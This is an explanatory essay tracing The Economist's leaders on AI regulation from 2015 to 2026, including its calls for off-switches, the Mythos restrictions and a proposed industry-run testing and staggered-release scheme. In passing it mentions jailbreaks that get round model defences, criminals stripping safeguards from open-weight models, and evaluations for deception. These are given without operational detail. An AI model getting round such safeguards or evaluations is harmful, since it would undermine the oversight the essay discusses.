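# The Economist's editorial positions on AI regulation under Zanny Minton Beddoes

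## Whose opinion is an Economist leader?

The Economist is a London weekly that calls itself a newspaper. James Wilson, a Scottish hatmaker, founded it in 1843 to campaign against the Corn Laws, tariffs that kept foreign grain out of Britain and made bread expensive. Parliament repealed the tariffs in 1846, but the paper kept publishing. By 2018, according to The Economist's *About us* page, its circulation had reached 1.5m, with less than a fifth in Britain. American and Canadian subscribers accounted for 57%, so its opinions about American law reach a largely North American readership.

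The Economist gives its opinions in leaders, which are short unsigned editorials. Since 2023 it has used them repeatedly to tell governments how to regulate artificial intelligence. In April 2026 the subtitle of one leader, *America wakes up to AI's dangerous power*, called a laissez-faire approach "no longer politically tenable or strategically wise", though people who know the paper as a defender of free markets tend to expect it to want few rules. How much weight to give such a statement depends partly on how the paper decides what its leaders say and how far they reflect the editor's own views.

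### How the paper makes a leader

Only leaders count as the paper's position. The rest of its output is news reports, briefings (long explanatory articles), special reports and essays by outside guests. The difference is easy to miss because nearly everything in print is unsigned, though a special report names its author once, in small type at the start, and a retiring editor signs a farewell editorial. The Economist also describes its stories as a blend of news and analysis that includes the paper's own perspective, so a news report can judge an AI company harshly without the paper calling for government action.

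Wilson wrote almost all of the first few issues himself, using anonymity and the first-person plural to sound like a staff. The paper now says it keeps articles anonymous because many writers can share one voice. According to its 2021 account of its methods, staff debate the leaders each week in meetings open to everyone on the editorial side, journalists often work on articles together, and editors rewrite some of them heavily. The account also quotes Geoffrey Crowther, editor from 1938 to 1956, who thought anonymity made the editor "not the master but the servant of something far greater than himself".

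Gideon Lichfield, who spent 16 years on the staff, gave a less lofty account of the Monday morning meetings in a 2015 article that Scroll.in republished. As many people as possible squeezed into the editor's office to argue over matters such as what the European Central Bank should do. The most senior got chairs, and the others stood or sat on the floor or window ledges. Lichfield saw the editor as part coach, part referee and keeper of a long intellectual tradition, which is one reason the job goes to insiders. All 13 candidates in the contest he described, including him, were current or former staff.

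Neither account mentions a vote. The editor runs the argument and presumably settles it, and some editors have also written leaders themselves. Lichfield recalls that Rupert Pennant-Rea, editor from 1986 to 1993, was known for getting up at four in the morning to write his. A leader need not match the opinions of the staff who discuss it. A journalist with 36 years at the paper, writing in The Independent's *So what's the secret of 'The Economist'?*, said that many colleagues were to the left of its editorial line, as he had been. A leader is best read as the institution's opinion, approved by the editor, who may or may not have drafted it.

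Owners have less say than at most newspapers. No shareholder may cast more than 20% of the votes at a general meeting, and trustees, who draw no dividends, must approve the choice of editor. But the company's directors interview the candidates and recommend one, and the board has included people with a stake in AI. Alex Karp, a co-founder of the data-analysis firm Palantir, joined it in 2016. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, joined in 2019 and was still a director in September 2023, when the paper's editor interviewed him about AI and told subscribers of the connection.

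That editor is Zanny Minton Beddoes, an economist by training. Before joining The Economist in 1994, she advised Poland's finance minister and spent two years at the International Monetary Fund, according to Aspen Ideas' profile *Zanny Minton Beddoes*. She was economics editor from 2007 to 2014, then ran the paper's business, finance, science and technology coverage, and became editor-in-chief in February 2015. She still held the post in September 2026, when *Economist video strategy* (Tobitt, 2026) described the weekly show she hosts on Insider, the paper's video service.

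### The liberal creed, and the kinds of regulation

The paper calls its politics liberal in the classical, 19th-century sense, meaning free trade, open markets, individual freedom and limited government. In August 2015 a rare letter from the editor, The Economist's *A new chapter* (2015), said that the paper served only "the liberal credo of open markets and individual freedom". The *About us* page of 2018 stressed that government should interfere as little as possible, especially in markets.

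Someone who had read only those statements could guess fairly confidently that The Economist would prefer existing law to new law, and competition to official approval. They would also expect it to suspect any rule that big AI companies welcome, since it began by fighting a law that protected domestic producers from competitors. But its principles leave room for regulation. The paper's stated starting point is that the state needs "an excellent reason" before it strips anyone of wealth or power. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a rule, and leaves open whether the dangers of AI meet it. A classical liberal who came to think that a new model could help someone build a weapon could easily support a check on it.

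"Regulation" can mean very different things here, and a paper that rejects one kind may want another. The terms below cover the main options.

| Term | What it means for AI | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Light-touch regulation | Existing laws apply to AI, with few or no new rules and no new regulator. | Nobody regulates the sale of second-hand bicycles as such; the ordinary law on theft and fraud does the work. |
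| Principles-based regulation | Rules state the aims that firms must meet and leave the methods open, instead of listing detailed categories and duties. | The law tells drivers to take due care, which is a different sort of rule from a sign that says 30. |
| Licensing | A model needs approval, from a government or a body it recognises, before its release. | A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until the medicines regulator approves it. |
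| Staggered release | Vetted users get a new model first and the public gets it later. | A restaurant serves invited guests for a week before it opens its doors. |
| Industry-led body | An organisation run by the industry sets and enforces standards under government oversight. | Britain's advertising industry pays for a watchdog that rules on misleading adverts, with public regulators behind it. |
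| Pause | Developers deliberately halt or slow work on the most advanced models. | A town stops issuing building permits while it redraws its flood map. |

These options can overlap. A government could make staggered release a condition of a licence, or a company could adopt it voluntarily. An industry-led body that only publishes standards is very different from a licensing authority, but it becomes one once the government recognises it and no model can be released without its consent.

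### The leader of May 2015

Minton Beddoes had been editor for about three months when The Economist published a leader on AI in its issue of 9 May 2015. Stephen Hawking and others had been warning about machines that might one day match or surpass humans in general intelligence. The paper accepted that such machines might be a long way off but said societies should plan for them anyway.

The leader argued by analogy with government bureaucracies, markets and armies, which it described as autonomous entities that people have long created and that have superhuman capacities and interests of their own. Each can do what unorganised individuals cannot, needs some autonomy to work, and can do great harm without just laws around it. Societies have found a suitable control for each, with civilians overseeing armies, regulators supervising markets, and bureaucracies required to be transparent and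 accountable. By the same reasoning, AI systems had to be open to scrutiny, and they also needed an off-switch because designers cannot foresee every situation. The leader maintained that neither constraint need hold back progress, and it closed by telling readers not to let the perils hide the benefits.

The choice of markets as an example is significant given the paper's creed, because The Economist presented regulated markets as normal and successful, and as a model for AI. Of the approaches in the table, the leader's demand is closest to principles-based regulation, since it sets two aims without specifying a method.

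Within the week, a science-policy blogger attacked the leader for making no attempt to define what the regulatory structures might look like or how anyone would enforce them. The post, *AI regulation* (2015), reprinted the leader's closing paragraphs and called the article "silly", though the blogger did not usually comment on such pieces. The complaint is fair to the passage reprinted, which does not say who would do the scrutinising, what companies would have to show them, who would hold the switch or what would happen to a firm that built a system without one. But the leader appeared more than seven years before ChatGPT, when there was hardly a product to write such rules for, and a case for planning ahead can be sound without draft legislation. Its weakest point is probably the assurance that the controls would not hold back progress, which it supported with little more than a mention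 of the nuclear bomb and traffic rules.

### What Minton Beddoes has said in her own name

Minton Beddoes has often talked about AI but rarely about its regulation. Her remarks come from her newsletters to subscribers and from interviews in which other people do most of the talking.

Minton Beddoes's Economist newsletters are better evidence of her views because they don't mix them with other people's answers. In *How to worry wisely about artificial intelligence* (April 2023), which introduced an issue largely about AI, she wrote that the new models left her "fascinated and awed" and that she had struggled with how to think about them. In *How AI can revolutionise science* (September 2023), she wrote of the technology's promise and perils. *The Economist Magazine Cover For 01/27/2024* (Minton Beddoes, 2024) presented a cover on how AI could transform lives in the emerging world.

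The fullest statement is The Economist's *The economics of superintelligence*, from July 2025, in which Minton Beddoes described conversations with leading figures in AI that had left her "excited and alarmed". Many of them were nervous in private about the risks, she wrote, but none felt able to slow down. If the first company or country to reach superintelligence gains a lead that nobody can close, everyone is stuck in a race that puts speed ahead of safety. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which each party acts sensibly but the group ends up with a result that none of them wants. The textbook remedy is a rule that binds them all, but she did not propose one. She turned instead to the possibility of explosive economic growth, and wrote that despite the risks the rise of superintelligence "should provoke wonder".

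In January 2026 Minton Beddoes chaired a discussion at Davos between Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The World Economic Forum published a transcript made by speech-recognition software, so the exact wording is a little uncertain. She mostly asked questions. She asked how confident the two men were that governments grasped the scale of the change, and whether a popular backlash might push governments into doing what "from your perspective" would be stupid things. With that phrase she attributed the judgement to her guests.

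She did make some claims of her own. She said that AI had had no discernible effect on the labour market so far, and that the economic studies she had seen attributed the rise in American unemployment to over-hiring after the pandemic. She compared the politics of AI with those of globalisation in the 1990s, when some workers lost their jobs, governments "didn't do enough" and the public turned against globalisation. That sounds like an argument for helping displaced workers early, though she did not make it explicitly. She also said that Amodei's idea of an international organisation for AI, modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, was "a million years from where we are". The Economist's leader of April 2023, *How to worry wisely about artificial intelligence*, had suggested that governments could form a body on that model. Her remark concerned what the politics of 2026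 would permit, so she could still think the body a good idea.

In one exchange, Amodei said that he would prefer Hassabis's longer timeline and asked why the companies could not slow down to match it. "Well, you could just slow down," Minton Beddoes replied. He answered that geopolitical rivals were building the same technology and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. She was challenging him as an interviewer, so her reply should not be read as support for a pause.

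The interview with Elon Musk, which the paper released on 23 July 2026, needs the same care. Musk told Minton Beddoes that AI would probably exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that people were unlikely to be in control in ten. According to the partial transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), she reminded him that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10-20%, and asked why he now seemed so relaxed. She also asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had that chance of blowing up. She seems to have found his calm hard to reconcile with his estimate, but her questions don't show what she thinks the chance is or what she would want a government to do about it.

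She disagreed with Musk outright only on economics and his politics. Musk proposed that the Treasury send people cheques once machines do the work. Novak (2026) recounts in *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* that she asked where the revenue would come from and said she was "enough of an economist" to know that the result would be inflation. She also told him that his utopian forecasts seemed inconsistent with his part in the tribal quarrels of social media.

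In the interview, Musk proposed giving rival laboratories, including Chinese ones, a week or two to inspect each other's models before release and report any dangers to Washington and Beijing. His proposal built on Hassabis's plan for an industry-run testing body. Minton Beddoes asked him whether he could cooperate in this way with people he disliked. The Economist's write-up, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, said that his decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests". That comment appeared in an unsigned news report, so it is neither a leader's opinion nor a statement by Minton Beddoes.

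## What rules did the paper ask for from 2023 to 2025?

In 2015 The Economist asked for AI that people could scrutinise and switch off, but did not say who would do either. It became more specific in its issue of 22 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, had just published an open letter, signed by Elon Musk, asking laboratories to pause work on the most advanced models for six months. The leader *How to worry wisely about artificial intelligence* was largely a reply to that letter. The Economist's *How GPT models could go wrong* (2023) reprints the leader, which opens with the letter's questions about automating fulfilling jobs and losing control of civilisation.

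### The leader of April 2023

The paper began with the odds of a catastrophe, citing a 2022 survey in which 48% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. A quarter put the risk at zero, and the median answer was 5%. The median understates how worried the field was, because if a few more researchers in every hundred had answered 10% or higher, it would have doubled.

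The Economist thought it wrong to dismiss these fears but gave several reasons to discount them. The disaster scenarios rested on guesswork and a leap from existing technology. In many of them, a rogue AI had unlimited energy, money and computing power, which people could withhold. Compared with other forecasters, experts tend to overstate the risks in their own field. And Musk, who was starting an AI company, would gain if his rivals stopped work.

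The suspicion about Musk held up. The Economist's *AI labs’ all-or-nothing race leaves no time to fuss about safety* (2025) recalled that he launched his Grok model only months after calling for a moratorium. The same article also reports evidence against trusting general forecasters over specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked biologists and professional forecasters when an AI would match a top team of human virologists. The median biologist said 2030 and the median forecaster said 2034. When the researchers ran the test on OpenAI's o3 model, it was already performing at that level. Both groups had predicted too late a date, and the forecasters were further off. The result concerns AI's skill rather than the chance of disaster, so it doesn't show that 5% was right, but it does weaken one reason for discounting that figure.

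The leader called a pause an over-reaction and unenforceable, but it barely argued that a pause couldn't be enforced. That depends on who enforces it. Companies can easily break a voluntary pause. A government with the power to inspect laboratories could presumably also order those in its own country to stop, but not those abroad.

The paper held that regulation was still necessary for more mundane reasons, such as bias, privacy and intellectual property. It compared what governments were doing. Britain proposed no new rules and no new regulator, and America was doing much the same, though Joe Biden's administration had started asking the public what a rulebook might contain. The EU's draft AI Act sorted uses of AI by risk, with stricter duties for the riskier ones and bans on a few. China made firms register their products and pass a security review before release, though the motive may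 have been politics more than safety.

The Economist concluded that a light-touch approach was unlikely to be enough. It argued that if AI was as important as cars, planes and medicines, it would need new rules, as those did. It called the EU's model "closest to the mark", but found its classification system overwrought and thought a principles-based law would be more flexible. It said governments should make companies disclose how they train, operate and monitor their systems, and should require inspections. Tighter rules could follow if needed, perhaps with a dedicated regulator and international treaties.

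The comparison with medicines would support licensing AI, since medicines need a licence, but the leader mentioned that option without endorsing it. It also called for inspections to begin before there was a dedicated regulator, so it is unclear who would have carried them out. Even so, the leader called for new legal duties when neither Britain nor America had proposed any.

### Two rival editorials

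The Spectator, another London weekly, made the case for free enterprise against regulators that a reader might have expected from The Economist. *Don't stifle AI*, its leading article of 10 June 2023, warned against rules born of panic. Its main evidence was genetically modified food. Britain had been a leader in the field until public anxiety brought regulation and the industry declined, while foreign growers carried on and Britons ended up eating GM food anyway. The Spectator also suspected that AI bosses were asking for rules because they feared small upstarts.

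In April The Economist had been just as suspicious of Musk and his call for a pause, but it had not treated the industry's support for rules as a reason to reject them.

The two weeklies chose analogies that suited their conclusions. Fears about genetically modified food proved exaggerated, so the rules on it look like a burden with no benefit. Cars, planes and medicines do kill people when firms are careless, and all three industries grew large under strict rules. Neither comparison shows how dangerous AI is. The Spectator also based its case on the false claim that developing AI does not need vast capital and that small start-ups therefore dominate it. By November The Economist was reporting that Microsoft had put $13bn into OpenAI, largely because of the cost of computing power. If only a handful of rich firms can build a frontier model, a rule that covers only those models threatens few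 small companies.

The Spectator wanted rules on deepfakes and other manipulative systems, and protection against hacking. It disagreed with The Economist about EU regulation. It wrote of the EU's "predilection for overregulation" seven weeks after The Economist had judged the EU's approach the best available.

The Guardian (2023), a left-leaning daily, argued on 7 April that AI was developing too fast for governments to delay, and that relying on developers to police themselves was not enough. This directly challenged the approach of Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, whose government had published its light-touch plan the month before. The Economist reached a similar practical conclusion two weeks later, in a cooler tone. The Guardian gave more weight to job losses and entrenched discrimination, while The Economist pointed out that new technology had so far created jobs to replace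 those it destroyed.

### Bletchley Park and the OpenAI boardroom

On 1 and 2 November 2023 Sunak's government brought about 100 politicians and executives to Bletchley Park to discuss AI safety. The Economist's preview, *The world wants to regulate AI, but does not quite know how* (2023), ran in the Business section of 28 October, so it is reporting and not the paper's opinion. It described disputes over which dangers mattered, whether rules should cover models or only their uses, and who should enforce them. It also identified a problem for the inspections that the April leader had called for. Tests of what a model can do were still "more art than science", and without reliable tests nobody could easily check whether a model complied with any rule.

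The paper's leader before the summit was headlined *Governments must not rush into policing AI*. Its April leader had ended by saying that the time to start laying foundations was now, so the emphasis had shifted from starting to not rushing. The headline does not prove that the paper had retreated, because the April leader had already rejected heavy regulation, and a government can demand disclosure immediately while taking time to decide who should police what.

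At the summit, 28 governments agreed that the risks of frontier systems needed addressing, but they passed no rules. The University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start* called the agreement much-needed progress but only a first step. Three weeks after the summit, events at OpenAI gave The Economist a new argument for rules.

The Economist's leader *The fallout from the weirdness at OpenAI* (2023) said the chief lesson of the crisis there was "the folly of solely relying on corporate structures to police technology". OpenAI's board belonged to a non-profit body with a duty to humanity rather than to shareholders, and this structure was supposed to keep the company safe. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, but almost the whole staff threatened to leave unless he returned, and by the 21st he was on his way back. The leader argued that even a board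 with good motives risked losing its staff and investors to another firm that would press ahead anyway. It also said it was unclear what entitled a few private citizens to act for 7.9bn people. The government had a much better claim, it argued, and could set limits on such companies by drafting regulation.

The Economist usually prefers competition as a remedy, but in November 2023 competition was the reason OpenAI's board failed as a safeguard, since Microsoft and others were ready to hire everyone the board might lose. The leader did not name the rules it wanted. It did say it was "just as well" that the past month had brought a flurry of political activity, including the Bletchley summit and a new American executive order. The paper welcomed this attention from politicians despite its reservations in October about rushing.

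### The American order and the European law

The executive order that Biden signed on 30 October 2023 required any firm that used more than 10²⁶ computational operations to train a model to notify the authorities and share its safety-test results. A computer doing a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to reach that number. The Economist's *AI needs regulation, but what kind, and how much?* (2024), one of the paper's "schools brief" explainers, noted that the threshold would cover only the very largest models and that everything else depended on voluntary commitments.

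The order gave The Economist part of what it had asked for in its April leader. Companies building the most powerful models had to disclose information, but only to the government, and the order did not set up regular inspections. Because Congress had not put the rules into law, the next president could cancel the order without Congress, and Donald Trump did so in January 2025.

The EU's AI Act, the first comprehensive law of its kind, came into force on 1 August 2024. It is mainly a product-safety law. In the schools brief's example, a writing assistant needs no regulation but a tool that helps radiologists does. The Act bans some uses, including real-time facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as finding kidnap victims. The makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks they pose. This requirement starts at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the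 American threshold.

The rules for models were a late addition. The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021 with uses such as sorting job applications in mind, and ChatGPT came out halfway through the negotiations. A chatbot has no single use, so it didn't fit clearly into a law that classified AI by use. This is good evidence for the paper's complaint about the classification system. A law requiring developers to find and limit the dangers of whatever they sold would have covered chatbots from the start, though companies would have known less about what they had to do.

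### The Californian bill

The paper took its firmest stand against a particular AI law in August 2024, when it opposed SB 1047. This Californian bill would have made developers of large models follow safety protocols and build in a "kill switch", to prevent weapons or cyber-attacks from causing mass casualties or damage above $500m. The Economist's *Regulators are focusing on real AI risks over theoretical ones. Good* (2024) appears to be a leader, because it gives an opinion in the paper's voice, leaves the explaining to the schools brief and tells the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto the bill.

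The article welcomed legislators' shift since Bletchley from "vague, hypothetical risks" to problems that AI was already causing, such as biased recruitment software, deepfake pornography and the use of artists' work without permission. It argued that existential risk was hard to quantify and therefore hard to legislate against. The paper liked the bill's protection for whistleblowers but thought the rest was based mostly on a "quasi-religious belief" in catastrophe. It accepted that specific safety regulations might be needed in time.

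Its priorities had changed little since April 2023, when it had also wanted rules for mundane reasons. But it had then asked for disclosure and inspections across the industry, and now it did not. The paper had also called for an off-switch itself in 2015, yet in 2024 it was sympathetic to critics who scorned a bill requiring one as owing more to science fiction than to reality.

According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), supporters of the bill answered some of these objections by saying that its "reasonable care" standard echoed existing law and that amendments had largely dealt with worries about open-source models. Anthropic warned that its work with biodefence and cyber experts showed a trend towards serious misuse.

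The leader's case on that point depended on the claim that anyone making nuclear or biological weapons needs tightly controlled tools and materials, so a chatbot's advice would not get them far. That is a good argument about plutonium, but the leader treated biological weapons as if they were no different. Eleven months later, the paper's article on the race between AI laboratories said that modified DNA, including that of pathogens, "is a mail-order product", and for that reason treated biology as the more accessible danger.

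Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, but for nearly the opposite reason. He worried that the bill would miss some of the danger, whereas The Economist doubted that there was much danger. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* quotes his letter, in which he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, called the decision a setback for oversight of massive corporations.

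### Washington and Brussels loosen their rules

The April leader proposed starting with modest duties and tightening them if the evidence got worse. In 2025 governments moved in the opposite direction. Trump's administration presented the earlier safety directives as obstacles to innovation, according to Social Europe's *China’s DeepSeek Is Changing the AI Race*. His vice-president, J.D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. An Economist article of January 2025, reprinted by Al Majalla as *Chinese AI is catching up, posing a dilemma for Donald Trump*, shows the pressure behind this shift. It presented generative AI as the technology America most needed, and cheap Chinese models as a threat to America's lead.

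Europe followed more slowly. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, called for a pause on the AI Act. In November 2025 the European Commission unveiled a plan to simplify its rules on AI and data, which The Irish Times (2025) described as an attempt at a difficult balance. The plan would delay the duties on high-risk uses, due in August 2026, by more than a year. People who think the EU puts regulation ahead of innovation were already using the Act as an example, according to the Financial Times' *How the AI Act became a case study for critics*.

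The Economist's 2023 criticism only partly supports this retreat. Replacing the overwrought categories with broader principles would have met its objection, but postponing them does not. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union’s AI Act* (2025) similarly argued that the law needed a way to track its effects and change course, and that a delay would leave the design flaws in place.

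In July 2025 the paper turned to what might happen if the AI laboratories succeeded. The editor's newsletter that week shows that the article on their race was a briefing, so its alarm about safety did not appear in a leader. In the issue's lead article, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the paper said that readers need not put high odds on the technology bosses being right to see that "their claim needs thinking through". That is a lower bar than the paper had set a year before, when it treated the difficulty of quantifying a risk as a reason not to legislate. But the lead article was about the economics of superintelligence, and in the quoted passage the paper called for thought rather than legislation.

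Tightening rules later is more likely to work if mistakes can be undone. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, summarises a study by the economist Joshua Gans. He argues that some harms are hard to assess without real deployment, so slowing down makes little sense as long as society can withdraw or repair what it has deployed. A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own computers. But a rule introduced after evidence of harm emerges comes too late for open-weight models, because companies cannot recall them, and anyone who has downloaded one can keep it and strip out the safeguards.

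Speed is the other difficulty. The AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force, and in that time the technology it was meant to govern changed a great deal. An expert group advising California concluded that waiting for stronger evidence could "make mitigation impossible" if capabilities leapt. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) rejected that reasoning and argued that governments should regulate particular applications and consider only the risk AI adds to that of older tools such as search engines. This is close to what The Economist had said about SB 1047, and it is a sound rule for loan decisions or facial recognition, where harm shows up case by case. It helps much less with a model that might help someone start an epidemic, because the first clear evidence of harm could be the epidemic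 itself.

The best argument for the paper's sequence is that disclosure produces the evidence on which later rules depend. Dario Amodei of Anthropic followed the same order. In 2025 his company backed transparency laws, including California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In 2026 Amodei wrote that "now the risks are clearly here" and that it was time for more serious and binding regulation. He has a commercial interest in those rules. But if he is right, the time for binding rules came about a year after the transparency laws, which is less time than the EU took to agree on its first step.

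## What changed in 2026, and does the paper now support licensing?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company decided against a general release. It gave access to about 50 big firms in computing, software and finance so that they could strengthen their defences first. Scott Bessent, America's treasury secretary, summoned the biggest banks for urgent talks. Nine days later The Economist declared that laissez-faire was no longer adequate. By early July it wanted a formal system of testing and staggered release for such models. That amounts to licensing, although The Economist did not say what should happen to a model that keeps failing its tests.

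### The leader of April 2026

In 2024 The Economist thought catastrophic risks were too hypothetical to legislate against. Anthropic's Mythos model removed much of that objection, at least for hacking. *America wakes up to AI's dangerous power* said that regulatory debates two years earlier had been about potential risks, whereas the models' abilities were now "already alarmingly powerful". It said Mythos could threaten banks and hospitals in the wrong hands. The paper thought Anthropic's boss was wise to hold the model back, but the article opened by asking whether a handful of men should control such a powerful technology.

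The leader's political argument is weaker than its security argument. Seven in ten Americans thought AI would hurt job opportunities, and local opposition to data centres was surging. The Economist said these voters had made up their minds about jobs before there was good evidence, and that AI had little or nothing to do with rising electricity prices. But it feared their anger would lead to overregulation, which was one reason it wanted sensible rules soon.

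The Economist dismissed nationalisation in a sentence, arguing that engineers can move freely between companies and that computing power is a commodity. Presumably it meant that if a government seized one laboratory, the staff would soon leave for another. The point about engineers holds as long as they have somewhere else to work. The point about computing power is harder to reconcile with the paper's leader of 18 June, which estimated that America had perhaps 15 times as much of it as Europe, because a government can do a lot with a commodity that is mostly on its own territory.

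The leader gave more space to a scheme that Anthropic had in effect begun. Trusted users would get the most powerful models early, as OpenAI was already arranging for vetted cyber-security professionals. Before a developer could sell such a model widely, the government could require a certificate from industry-led bodies that had tested it for different uses. This would avoid having to create a regulator, which is slow. Developers could charge their few early customers more, and the government could make it harder for China to copy the best models.

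Testing models separately for each use would let a company sell one for drafting contracts, say, while its ability to find software flaws stayed restricted. But abilities probably can't be separated so cleanly, because a model that writes software well is likely to be good at finding flaws in it too.

The paper then gave more space to criticising the scheme than to describing it. It argued that limited release would reduce competition and strengthen the established companies. Firms that repeatedly missed out on early access would fall behind, leaving America with a two-tier economy. The paper also argued that lobbyists would have much to gain under an administration it considered unusually corrupt. It added that open-source competitors, some of them Chinese, were only months behind, and that there was no obvious way to make them follow the rules.

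The Economist called these problems grave but still thought that "a workable scheme" might be taking shape. In its leader, the paper described what the government could demand without recommending that it do so, and did not solve any of the problems it had raised. The paper had barely mentioned licensing in 2023, but now it was examining a version of it in detail.

### Licensing by telephone

The Trump administration soon began restricting models without any such scheme. The Economist's news report *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* describes the confusion. On 2 June Donald Trump issued an executive order that asked laboratories to let the government see new models early and to help it deal with cyber risks. They were already doing both. The White House insisted the order created no mandatory licence.

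Ten days later the administration ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from Mythos and Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. The reason was a supposed jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's defences. Anthropic said the concern was overblown but switched the models off for everyone because it saw no other way to comply.

On 26 June OpenAI said that only a handful of trusted partners would get its newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly warned OpenAI's boss, Sam Altman, by phone not to release it without approval. OpenAI submitted a list of companies, and the government reportedly removed some that were outside America. The same day, the government eased the controls on Mythos for about 100 American firms and institutions. Britain's AI Security Institute, a respected tester of frontier models, could use Sol but not the latest Mythos.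 On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the ban on Fable, after Anthropic changed its safety protections.

The Economist's *AI has granted America vast new power* (2026), the cover leader of 18 June, had predicted that the ban would not last and said that its legal basis was unclear. But it accepted some restrictions, saying that the best models were too dangerous for public hands if they could disable crucial infrastructure or help someone create a pandemic. This position was very different from the one in its leader on California's SB 1047. The paper also described the drawbacks of shutting out foreigners. Many of Anthropic's staff were not American, and the firm said that 80% of its consumer use was overseas.

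The episode is a poor test of licensing, because a licensing law would specify what a company had to prove and to whom. In June the laboratories knew neither. Under the executive order, a "classified benchmarking process" to judge how good new models were at hacking was due by August, but only a handful of people at the laboratories held the security clearances needed to see the standard.

### Politicians set the risk, industry runs the tests

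The Economist set out its own remedy in early July in *America should not imprison frontier AI*. The article reads like a leader, though The Nightly, the Australian outlet that republished it, does not give its section. It noted that America created the Federal Reserve after a financial panic and its securities regulator during the Depression. The paper said AI had not yet caused a calamity but might, so it found the administration's wish to act first understandable, but it called the results so far "a mess".

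The Economist thought a permanent block was unworkable because of China. The best Chinese models were only months behind, and most were open-weight. One of them, Z.ai's GLM 5.2, already matched the best American models of the previous generation. A shortage of chips and American efforts against distillation (training a model on a better model's answers) would slow the Chinese laboratories down, but the paper thought the delay would be only "months, or a year at most". America could ban Chinese models, but their makers would still have a vast home market.

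The paper also thought a block undesirable, because the intelligence that makes a model dangerous also makes it useful, and because societies adapt best to gradual change. Suppose a laboratory produces a new generation every six months and regulators hold each one back for two years. The few people with access would be four generations ahead of everyone else. The Economist worried about the power this would give them, and about the chaos when the models finally came out.

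The Economist called an evaluation period followed by staggered release "a good start" that needed formalising. It proposed that elected leaders decide how much risk to tolerate, then leave the testing to industry bodies under government oversight. Those bodies would draw on the knowledge of the laboratories, research groups and foreign institutes. The paper modelled this arrangement on those in finance and electricity.

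The best-known body of this kind in American finance is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private non-profit. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public must join and help fund it. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve most of its rules and can overturn its punishments.

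The North American Electric Reliability Corporation does a similar job for the power grid. Its standards were voluntary until Congress made them binding after a blackout in 2003 cut power to about 50m people in America and Canada. The industry still drafts the standards, and the federal energy regulator can approve one, send it back or order a new one on a particular subject.

Both bodies police firms that cannot easily go elsewhere. A broker who wants American customers must join, and a power station is wired to the grid. Power companies also have a reason to want strict standards for one another, because they suffer from one another's carelessness. AI laboratories share some of that interest, since a disaster at one would cause trouble for all of them, but a developer abroad can put a model online without joining such a body.

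Google preferred oversight by an industry-funded body, while Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a government agency. Of the laboratories, only Anthropic favoured a government veto on releases. The paper's proposal is therefore closest to Google's. The Economist's *The squabble between America's government and Anthropic* disclosed that Anthropic sponsors the paper's Insider shows. The paper criticised Washington's treatment of its sponsor but did not adopt the sponsor's preferred form of regulation.

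Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a more detailed plan in July, also modelled on the private regulator of the securities industry. According to Ojha's *Please Look Up*, developers would hand over frontier models before release, and evaluators would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and deception. Passing these tests could eventually become a condition of access to the American market for all models, including foreign and open ones.

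Hassabis went further than The Economist in two ways. His plan explicitly covers open models, whereas The Economist had asked in April how anyone could make them follow the rules and had no answer in July. He also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a general slowdown if the risks were getting out of control. The Economist's 14 July article about his plan was a news report, not a leader.

### A Mythos-class model meets an open rival

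A hypothetical example shows what the paper's scheme could achieve. In January a laboratory finishes a model that can hack as well as Mythos. Congress has already banned public products that enable an amateur to break into a hospital's network. The industry body tests the model, finds that it does this, and refuses to certify it for general sale. In February about 100 vetted firms get access and start repairing their software.

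Meanwhile, the lab trains the model to refuse most requests for help with hacking, much as Anthropic added safeguards to Mythos to make Fable. The body certifies this version in May, and the lab starts selling it. If somebody finds a jailbreak in June, the lab can fix it or withdraw the model.

In July a Chinese laboratory publishes an open-weight model that is just as good at hacking. The Economist, in its news report on the June restrictions, put the Chinese lag at roughly six to ten months, so this is near the early end of that range. Nobody has submitted the model for testing. The American government can forbid American firms to use it, but a criminal gang will download it anyway and remove any safeguards.

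From then on the scheme cannot keep the ability away from attackers. It has allowed five months of repairs, but their value depends on who made them. If one of the vetted firms writes an operating system, its corrections protect everyone who installs the update. But a flaw in a hospital's own ageing software will remain unless the hospital, or someone working for it, also had access. So the government should probably choose early users by how many people depend on their software, which would not always favour the firms that lobby most effectively.

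Keeping the original American model restricted after July would make matters worse, because the hospital's attackers would have a powerful tool that its defenders lacked. The Economist noted in its leader of 18 June that if an attacker has version 5 and the defender has only version 4, one extra flaw found by the newer model is enough for an attack. This is the strongest reason for the paper's view that restrictions should be temporary.

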